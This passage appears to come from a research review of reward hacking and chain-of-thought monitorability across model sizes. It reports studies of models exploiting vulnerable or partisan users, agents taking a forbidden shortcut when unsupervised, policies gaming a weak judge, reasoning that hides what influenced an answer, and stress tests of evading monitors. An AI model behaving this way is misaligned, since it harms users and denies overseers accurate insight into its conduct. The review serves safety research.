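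In this invented example, GRPO treats two model sizes differently. Suppose a gameable user gives 7 points to an answer that encourages drinking. A small model's best safe answer is clumsy and earns 4, while a large model's earns 7. If one of the small model's five answers encourages drinking and the rest are safe, the harmful one gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. All five of the large model's answers earn 7, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't push it toward harm. Now suppose that agreeing with a user's politics earns 9 and a neutral answer earns 3 at every size. Training then favors agreement in both models, and the one that recognizes the user's politics more reliably will exploit them more.

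The last row of the table fits this account. Eshuijs and colleagues fitted a regression to over 15,000 answers to gameable users, and the harm score explained 65% of the variation in reward in Political QA but only 5% in Therapy Talk. They warn that the 5% figure may be low because the models wrote few harmful answers there, rather than because the judge gave less weight to harm. Either way, the match is only suggestive because there are just three environments.

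Another possible reason the larger models exploited users more is that they learned more from the same 300 steps. They reached clearly higher rewards in Action Advice and Political QA, the two environments in which they exploited more. In Therapy Talk, the link between size and reward was weaker and not significant.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers changed Action Advice in cumulative stages to make it resemble Therapy Talk. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Adding character traits that described the user as vulnerable moved the correlation slightly further, but the results varied a lot. Finally, drawing all user messages from the same pool brought the correlations close to those in Therapy Talk. With this change, the wording of a message no longer revealed which users were gameable.

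The researchers' explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit signs that care is needed, such as a therapist's role, and are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This is plausible, but the stages don't fully establish it. The researchers conclude that large models are safer only when they have the role and the wording clues are absent, but they never tested the general chatbot without those clues. They also changed the reward judge's prompt along with the chatbot's role, so the therapist framing may have affected which responses earned high ratings as well as how the models behaved.

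### Safety training before the exploit appears

Eshuijs and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B with the same recipe in Therapy Talk, and both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models. Safety training, rather than size itself, therefore seems to protect the 7B chat models. The researchers trained no base models at other sizes, so it is unclear whether the same safety training protects larger models better or the developers' training differed between sizes.

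The protection was hard to detect before training. The 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen models all started with a gap of zero, then diverged during training. The probability each starting model assigned to harmful answers relative to safe ones didn't help either, since it had almost no correlation with model size in any environment.

Safety benchmarks also predicted little about exploitation. The researchers chose models that Ren and colleagues had already scored for *Safetywashing*, which let them compare exploitation with seven existing safety measures. Correlations between jailbreak resistance and exploitation ranged from −0.09 to +0.21. The test of sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) was a far better predictor in Action Advice, where models with safer scores exploited users less (−0.87). But its correlation was only −0.57 in Political QA, where sycophancy is the exploit, and +0.31 in Therapy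 Talk, and neither was significant.

Even the Action Advice result may partly reflect capability. Capability rises with sycophancy in the *Safetywashing* data, and it predicted exploitation in Action Advice as well as sycophancy did. A test for discrimination shows the same problem. Models with better scores exploited users less in Therapy Talk (correlation −0.64) but more in Political QA (+0.65), and model size correlated with exploitation in the same directions. The test would therefore have helped someone choose a safe model for RL in Therapy Talk but misled them in Political QA.

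Eshuijs and colleagues also conclude that training a model on its own answers (*on-policy* training) preserves a safety buffer that is absent in imitation and in *off-policy* RL, which learns from answers written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. They reason that GRPO can't reinforce a harmful answer that the model never writes. But they report no off-policy or imitation runs, so their claim about those methods is a hypothesis.

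The idea is reasonable, and it agrees with the larger loss of refusals that Cho and colleagues measured after imitation. But the buffer may be weaker than it first appears. A model that gives harmful encouragement 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of doing so in any one group of five answers. Over a whole run, it writes 1,500 answers to gameable users, and about 15 of those would be harmful. GRPO can give a rare success a large advantage, which could explain the 4B model's late jump.

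The comparison with earlier work doesn't test the claim either, because both methods are on-policy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), whose environments the researchers adapted, sampled 160 conversations at a time from the model being trained, then trained it on the 10 with the highest rewards and the 10 with the lowest. A behavior that occurs in 1% of conversations has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160, so this method finds rare exploits sooner.

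### Observed and hidden reward in text gridworlds

In the chatbot study, exploitation usually goes against a model's safety training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied exploits that break no rule the models have learned. They turned *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small map puzzles, into text and trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. They used the same GRPO settings for every size, with four attempts per group.

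In two of the puzzles, training uses an *observed reward*, while a separate *hidden reward* measures what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal by crossing a particular tile. The observed reward deducts points for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always does. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can collect points by stepping on and off the same arrow.

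The next table gives approximate scores before and after RL. A dash means that the researchers describe the outcome without giving a number.

| Size | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −50 → – | −50 → 0 | −36 → – | −29 → – |
| 3B | −47 → – | −53 → 0 | −32 → – | −25 → – |
| 7B | −50 → +25 | −56 → +10 | −24 → +22 | −23 → 0 |
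| 14B | −63 → +40 | −63 → +25 | −35 → +22 | −29 → 0 |

Every size learned both exploits. The 7B figures for Absent Supervisor cover only two of three seeds because the other stalled. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14B runs on these two puzzles for lack of compute after more than 100 steps but before they converged, so longer training might have changed the gap. They report three 14B seeds only for the other two puzzles in the study.

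They write that the gap in Absent Supervisor narrows at 14B, but based on the rounded scores it is 15 points at both 7B and 14B. Judging by their scores, each unsupervised shortcut lowers the hidden score by 30 points, so a gap of 15 means one such shortcut in every two episodes. If the supervisor is absent about half the time, both models took the shortcut at nearly every opportunity, and the gap may have had no room to vary.

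The 14B model may also have learned to go around the tile when supervised and take the shortcut across it otherwise, which would avoid penalties without changing the gap between observed and hidden reward. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, tested without training on the puzzle, took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and scored about 28 observed and 13 hidden. The trained 14B model scored 12 points higher on both, which this behavior could explain. If so, the model with the best hidden reward is also the one whose behavior depends most on supervision. Counting shortcuts separately with and without the supervisor would settle this.

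Çağatan and Zhao conclude that RL fails to improve hidden reward and sometimes lowers it. Their baselines contradict this for Absent Supervisor, where hidden reward rose by at least 50 points at every size. Training made the models much better at reaching the goal but also taught them the shortcut. Both the hidden score and the gap matter, because a model that wandered aimlessly would have a small gap but a very low hidden score.

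The study tests exploration more than willingness to break rules. The prompts described the map and the possible moves but not the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe, so a model could not know that an unsupervised shortcut was wrong. The researchers think the models' initial competence hurts their performance, because the models find a profitable move at once and stop looking for a better one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and neither a longer memory of past moves nor finer-grained credit for each step prevented it.

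In the other two puzzles, the observed reward matches the intended goal. In one, models of all sizes learned to cope with a changed layout. In the other, models up to 7B moved into water, apparently because this ended the episode early and avoided the small penalty for each extra step. One 14B seed reached the goal, but this result did not repeat reliably across seeds.

### A weak grader and three model sizes

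Some developers use RL on open-ended questions, such as medical ones, by giving a judge model a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should contain. The reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. (Criteria that describe faults need a slightly different formula.) A model can raise this reward by writing better answers or by writing answers that the judge wrongly credits.

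In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used identical GRPO settings to train 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5-Instruct models on medical questions. They deliberately chose a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, for training. For evaluation, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, and a criterion counted toward the reference reward only if all three agreed that the answer met it.

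The training judge's reward converged to a similar level at all three sizes, but the panel's reward was higher for larger models. To measure exploitation, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every size.

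Whether size matters therefore depends on the measure. The share of wrongly credited gains grew equally at all three sizes, so larger models were no more resistant by this measure. But the gap between the training reward and the panel's reward was smaller for larger models, because the training reward was about the same at each size while the panel's reward rose with size. Neither result can be seen from the training judge's scores alone.

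The timing of the peak in the panel's reward also differed by model size. The reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B model and step 200 for the 14B, well before training ended, while the 32B model reached its highest value at step 400, its final checkpoint. The decline may start later for the 32B model, or its run may have been too short to show one, since the 7B run lasted 475 steps. Each size had only one training seed, and the published error bars cover only the choice of evaluation prompts.

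Replacing the judge mattered far more than changing the model's size. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7B model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria had been credited wrongly, with no upward trend. In a preliminary test, the two judges had agreed with the panel on 92% and 83% of criteria. A nine-point difference in accuracy on ordinary answers thus became a much larger difference in exploitation, because RL reinforces answers that the judge wrongly credits.

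The panel's reward uses the same rubrics, so it also measures quality only indirectly. The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should include, and little on errors or padding. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the 7B model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The study reports this comparison only for the 7B model, so the larger models' higher panel scores may reflect better medical answers, more thorough coverage of the rubric, or both.

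### When size helps and when it makes exploitation worse

Differences in how hard rewards are to exploit can be enough to produce different trends with model size. Stepping back and forth over an arrow and adding material that a careless judge will credit are both so simple that even a 1.5B model finds them, so a larger model's extra skill helps little. In Political QA, the model has to infer what the user believes and argue for it convincingly, which a larger model can do better.

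Larger size can help when greater skill also lets a model earn the reward honestly, as it seems to through good conversation in Therapy Talk. The panel's scores in the rubric study may be a milder example, since the larger models earned the same training reward with more credits that were confirmed when checked. When the reward comes mostly from the bad behavior itself, as in Political QA, a more skilled model has no such alternative.

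Safety training matters only if it covers the exploit. Chat models have probably been trained not to encourage a patient to drink, and the therapist role may trigger that training. They have had no comparable training on unsupervised shortcuts on a text map or partly met criteria in a hidden rubric. This could explain why the clearest protective effect of model size appears in Therapy Talk and why that effect disappeared in the base models.

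These explanations are tentative because they come from comparing studies that differ in model families, group sizes, rewards and measures. Eshuijs and colleagues' Action Advice environment would be a good place to test them within one model family. An experimenter could train four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with every combination of role (therapist or general chatbot) and wording clues (present or absent), keeping the reward judge's prompt fixed. Comparing the models at equal reward as well as after equal numbers of training steps would show whether the larger ones exploit more or have only learned more. If the size trend still reversed when the role changed, the model's response to its role would be the likely cause, because the reward criteria would be the same in both conditions.

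## Whether the written reasoning stays informative

A model's final answers often don't reveal that it has exploited its reward, so developers also use *monitors*, usually other language models, to read its chain of thought. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors that could see a coding agent's reasoning caught more reward hacking than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

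Reasoning RL could make the chain of thought less useful for studying safety behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, whereas rewarding correct outcomes does little to keep a model's reasoning readable. Training several model sizes in the same way could show whether this happens and whether it depends on size, but the experimenter must first define "informative".

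### Dependence, disclosure and monitorability

*Dependence* means that the answer relies on the written steps. Researchers test it by changing or deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes. *Disclosure* means that the steps mention whatever influenced the answer. Researchers test it by adding a hint to the question and, when the answer moves toward the hint, checking whether the steps mention it. *Monitorability* means that a monitor can predict the model's behavior from the written steps, for example whether the model will cheat in its code.

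A chain can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer, writes that it will use it, and then adds a page of calculation. The chain discloses the leak and a monitor can use it to predict the answer, but changing the calculation wouldn't change the answer. Another model might copy a leaked number into its third step without saying where it came from, and calculate from there. Its answer depends on the steps, but the chain doesn't disclose the leak.

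Fu and colleagues give a real case in which the written reasoning is misleading about what influenced the answer. They asked Qwen3.5-9B how to market an app that collects user data, and told it that downloads might suffer if it didn't emphasize privacy. The model reasoned that it had to refuse to deceive users, then recommended privacy as the main selling point. Three monitors judged this reasoning four times each, and only one of the twelve judgments detected that the pressure for downloads had influenced the model.

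### How much the answer depends on the steps

Early evidence suggested that larger models depend less on their written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Anthropic models of up to 175B parameters the same multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought. On seven of eight tests, reasoning changed the 13B model's answer more often than the 175B model's. On addition problems, answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and easier sums, probably because the models could do those sums without writing anything down.

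Matching answers can also have a duller cause. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, although it knows nothing. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three open model families and corrected for this:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{P(\text{same answer with and without reasoning})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling the options})}$$

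The model that always picks A scores 1. A model that knows the answers might match 90% of the time, but with four options the correct answer keeps its letter in only a quarter of shuffles, so this model scores 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. After the correction, the weak models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and the score rose with accuracy ($R^2=0.74$, compared with 0.025 before). Bentham and colleagues doubt that such a measure is very informative about faithfulness. Part of the correlation may come from the correction itself, since knowing the answers lowers the denominator.

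Xin used a task with a known correct state at every step, to avoid multiple choice. Four lettered boxes change places in 2 to 24 swaps, and the model writes the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. For example, the boxes start as A B C D, and swapping the first two gives B A C D. If Xin changes that step to C A B D and the next instruction is to swap the last two, a model that follows the edit answers C A D B, while one that reworks the problem from the beginning answers B A D C.

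The table gives the results for Qwen3, with the base model before the slash and the post-trained model after it.

| Qwen3 size | Steps correct up to the edit position, without an edit (%) | Answer follows the edit, all problems (%) | Answer follows the edit, problems with correct earlier steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.6 / 22.5 | 15.9 / 17.8 | 38.9 / 43.5 |
| 1.7B | 53.3 / 93.4 | 38.4 / 85.4 | 58.3 / 86.1 |
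| 4B | 96.6 / 96.2 | 93.1 / 91.3 | 93.4 / 91.2 |
| 8B | 97.9 / 88.8 | 93.4 / 94.1 | 93.4 / 94.1 |
| 14B | 99.8 / 99.9 | 97.3 / 99.6 | 97.3 / 99.6 |

Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same rise with size. Across all 25 models in the study (apparently counting a 4-bit copy of one), the rate at which models followed edits had a 0.99 correlation with their accuracy on the steps. Xin describes this as confirming the link that Bentham and colleagues found, but that link ran in the opposite direction, with more accurate models seeming to depend less on their reasoning in multiple-choice tests.

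Most of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Without written steps, the capable models were at chance on problems with four or more swaps, so their answers had to come from the steps. On two-swap problems, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without steps rose from 9% at 0.6B to 58% at 14B. Xin expects models to eventually depend less on the written steps for such short problems, as Lanham and colleagues saw on easy questions.

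The 0.99 correlation partly reflects ability, because a model that can't track boxes can't follow an edit either. Xin therefore ran a second analysis using only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the position of the edit. Among the 12 models that met this condition on at least half of the problems, larger models still tended to follow the edit more often (a rank correlation of 0.80). Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their steps even when correctness is equal.

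This control is incomplete because a small model can get the early steps right and still make a mistake after the edit. No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of runs. When the weaker models failed to follow the edit, they mostly reached a different wrong arrangement or gave no valid answer, so they seem to have made errors in tracking the boxes rather than ignored the written step. Dividing each model's rate of following the edit by how often it continues correctly from an unedited step would make the comparison fairer.

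From 4B upward, the base and post-trained Qwen3 models differ by less than 3 percentage points on problems with correct earlier steps. The scores had plenty of room to fall, so this is decent evidence that Qwen3's post-training didn't greatly reduce dependence on those steps in this task. But the Qwen Team produced all five of these post-trained models by distillation, so the result isn't evidence about reasoning RL. Xin also switched off their thinking mode, which could matter because *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that thinking models are generally more faithful than others, though still sometimes unfaithful. The task, swapping boxes, is also synthetic and gives a model no incentive to hide anything.

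### Monitorability during reasoning RL

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured monitorability throughout reasoning RL. They trained only two models, DeepSeek-AI's distilled 1.5B and Qwen3-4B. The models come from different families, and both had already learned to write long chains of thought. Each GRPO run lasted 800 steps and used problems from mathematics, code, science or instruction following, or a mixture of these. They rewarded correctness and gave a small bonus for using the required format.

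Each test added a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a professor supposedly endorsed a wrong answer, or a leaked piece of grading code. A monitor then read the model's response and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitor's instructions required an explicit mention of the hint, so the score combines monitorability with disclosure. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the table gives average changes for the two models.

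| Training problems | Largest gain by step 300 | Further change after that peak |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, although the first column overstates the typical improvement because it uses the best of several checkpoints. Training Qwen3-4B on science, however, lowered its monitorability on code questions and on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming).

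Instruction-following problems helped most consistently. When Xiong and colleagues trained on the other three kinds for 600 steps and then on instruction following for 600 more, scores peaked at 0.57 for the 1.5B model and 0.64 for the 4B. Without the instruction-following problems, the peaks were 0.42 and 0.54, though those runs were also 400 steps shorter.

Monitorability did not consistently rise or fall with capability. In the 1.5B model, the two tended to rise together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In the 4B model, the correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Training the 1.5B model only on instruction following made it more monitorable while its general performance dropped substantially.

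The chains may have become better at mentioning hints without having more influence on the answer. Checkpoints with higher monitorability attended more to the prompt while reasoning and while answering, and they often attended less to the reasoning while answering. But attention is an unreliable guide to cause and effect. In a more direct test, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a draft chain and checked whether the final answer changed with it. The measured dependence mostly rose and fell with monitorability for Qwen3-4B, but the link varied between subjects for the 1.5B model.

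Two side experiments on the 1.5B model matter for anyone training several sizes. Average monitorability reached 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones. A fixed set of problems is harder for a small model, so the same recipe could improve monitorability less at 1.5B than at 32B for that reason alone. Raising the limit on answer length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29. (OpenAI's earlier work on monitorability had identified reasoning length at test time as a factor.)

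### Dependence before and after RL

The experiment closest to a proper ladder test comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They applied reasoning RL to Qwen2.5-Instruct at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, using puzzles and other problems that a program can check. Their measure of dependence cuts off the chain after each token and asks how far the model still is from its final view:

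$$\text{dependence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after reading the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning. A model that finds the answer halfway through the chain and spends the rest checking it gets about half the maximum score, so longer checking after RL could lower the score even if the model still used the steps to reach its answer.

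They also measured *sufficiency*. After deleting the stated answer from the chain, they asked GPT-4o mini to solve the problem twice, once from the chain alone and once with the question added. The chain counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

At 3B, the size for which the tasks were chosen and the main results reported, dependence fell on 19 of 40 tasks during RL, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended near zero, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason, or better. RL had apparently taught the model to solve these tasks without using its chain of thought.

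That result is compatible with Xin's, because a model of this size has no such option on box-swapping problems with four or more swaps. The starting checkpoint also matters. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small set of good worked solutions before RL, both measures were substantially higher and rose further during RL.

### Why capable models can look harder to monitor

*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests monitorability on a wide range of tasks. According to Fu and colleagues, some tasks add a hint or a pressure to the prompt, while others test whether the chain of thought reveals the solution steps or justifies the outcome. The benchmark also includes stress tests with instructions to leave out important information or evade the monitor. Xin reports that more capable models tend to be less monitorable on the benchmark, and that monitorability is higher when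 the deciding factor shapes the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer.

This is consistent with dependence rising with size, because a large model can follow its written steps closely and still leave out why it chose them. Difficulty also affects the two properties differently. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder questions, where a stuck model may take the hint without mentioning it, whereas Xin found the strongest evidence that models depend on their written steps when problems are too hard to solve without them.

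The usual scoring method may add to the apparent decline. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability $p_1$ when it sees the hint and $p_0$ when it doesn't. Some of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, and at least a share $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ occurred because of the hint. If the monitor flags a share $D$ of all the hinted answers, Fu and colleagues prove that its detection rate for answers caused by the hint satisfies

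$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{D+R-1}{R}\right)\ \le\ \text{detection rate}\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{D}{R}\right)$$

The usual score, including the one in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, uses only the upper limit. Suppose a model gives the hinted wrong answer 50% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, and the monitor flags half of the wrong answers given with the hint. The detection rate could be between 17% and 83%. If RL then makes the model more accurate, so that it gives the wrong answer only 5% of the time without the hint but still 50% with it, the range narrows to 44–56%. The usual score falls from 83% to 56%, although the monitor still flags half of the answers.

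The two limits can give opposite results in real data too. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to explain the influence of its prompts, its score on one set of logic problems rose by 12 points out of 100 with the upper limit and fell by 6 with the lower.

Accuracy also affects how often chains are unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69% of the chains that human annotators labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. A larger or better-trained model could therefore have fewer unfaithful chains simply because it makes fewer mistakes. A study of several sizes should report the rate of unfaithful chains separately for right and wrong answers.

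### Measuring all three on one ladder

No published study seems to have given several sizes of one model family the same reasoning RL and measured all three properties before and after. Such an experiment would need the following tests at every size and stage.

| Property | Test | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Replace one step with a wrong one and see whether the answer follows it | Accuracy without written steps, and how often the model continues correctly from an unedited step |
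| Disclosure | Add a hint and check whether the chain mentions it when the answer changes | How often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint |
| Monitorability | Have one fixed monitor predict behavior from the chain | How well the same monitor predicts it from the prompt alone |

The dependence test should include some problems that every model can solve without written steps and some that no model can solve without them. All comparisons in the hint tests should use the same questions. Xiong and colleagues drop any question on which the hint doesn't raise the rate of hinted answers, so training can change which questions are included.

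The monitorability test should include harmful requests, since the rest of the experiment measures compliance with them. *SafeChain* showed that a model can reason unsafely and still answer safely. A monitor that flags every unsafe thought would therefore often wrongly predict compliance.

Readability needs its own check, because a chain can determine the answer and still be hard to follow. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to study RL that rewards short reasoning. After 200 steps, GPT-OSS-120B's average rating on graduate-level science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Penalizing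 length at only some model sizes would therefore confound the comparison between them.

The dependence test takes little enough compute to try before training anything. Xin ran all 25 models on a single 16 GB graphics card, and Zeng and colleagues' public models would allow a before-and-after comparison at five sizes. If dependence dropped for two-swap problems but stayed high for longer ones, RL would probably have taught the models to work out short sequences of swaps without writing them down, rather than to ignore their reasoning in general.
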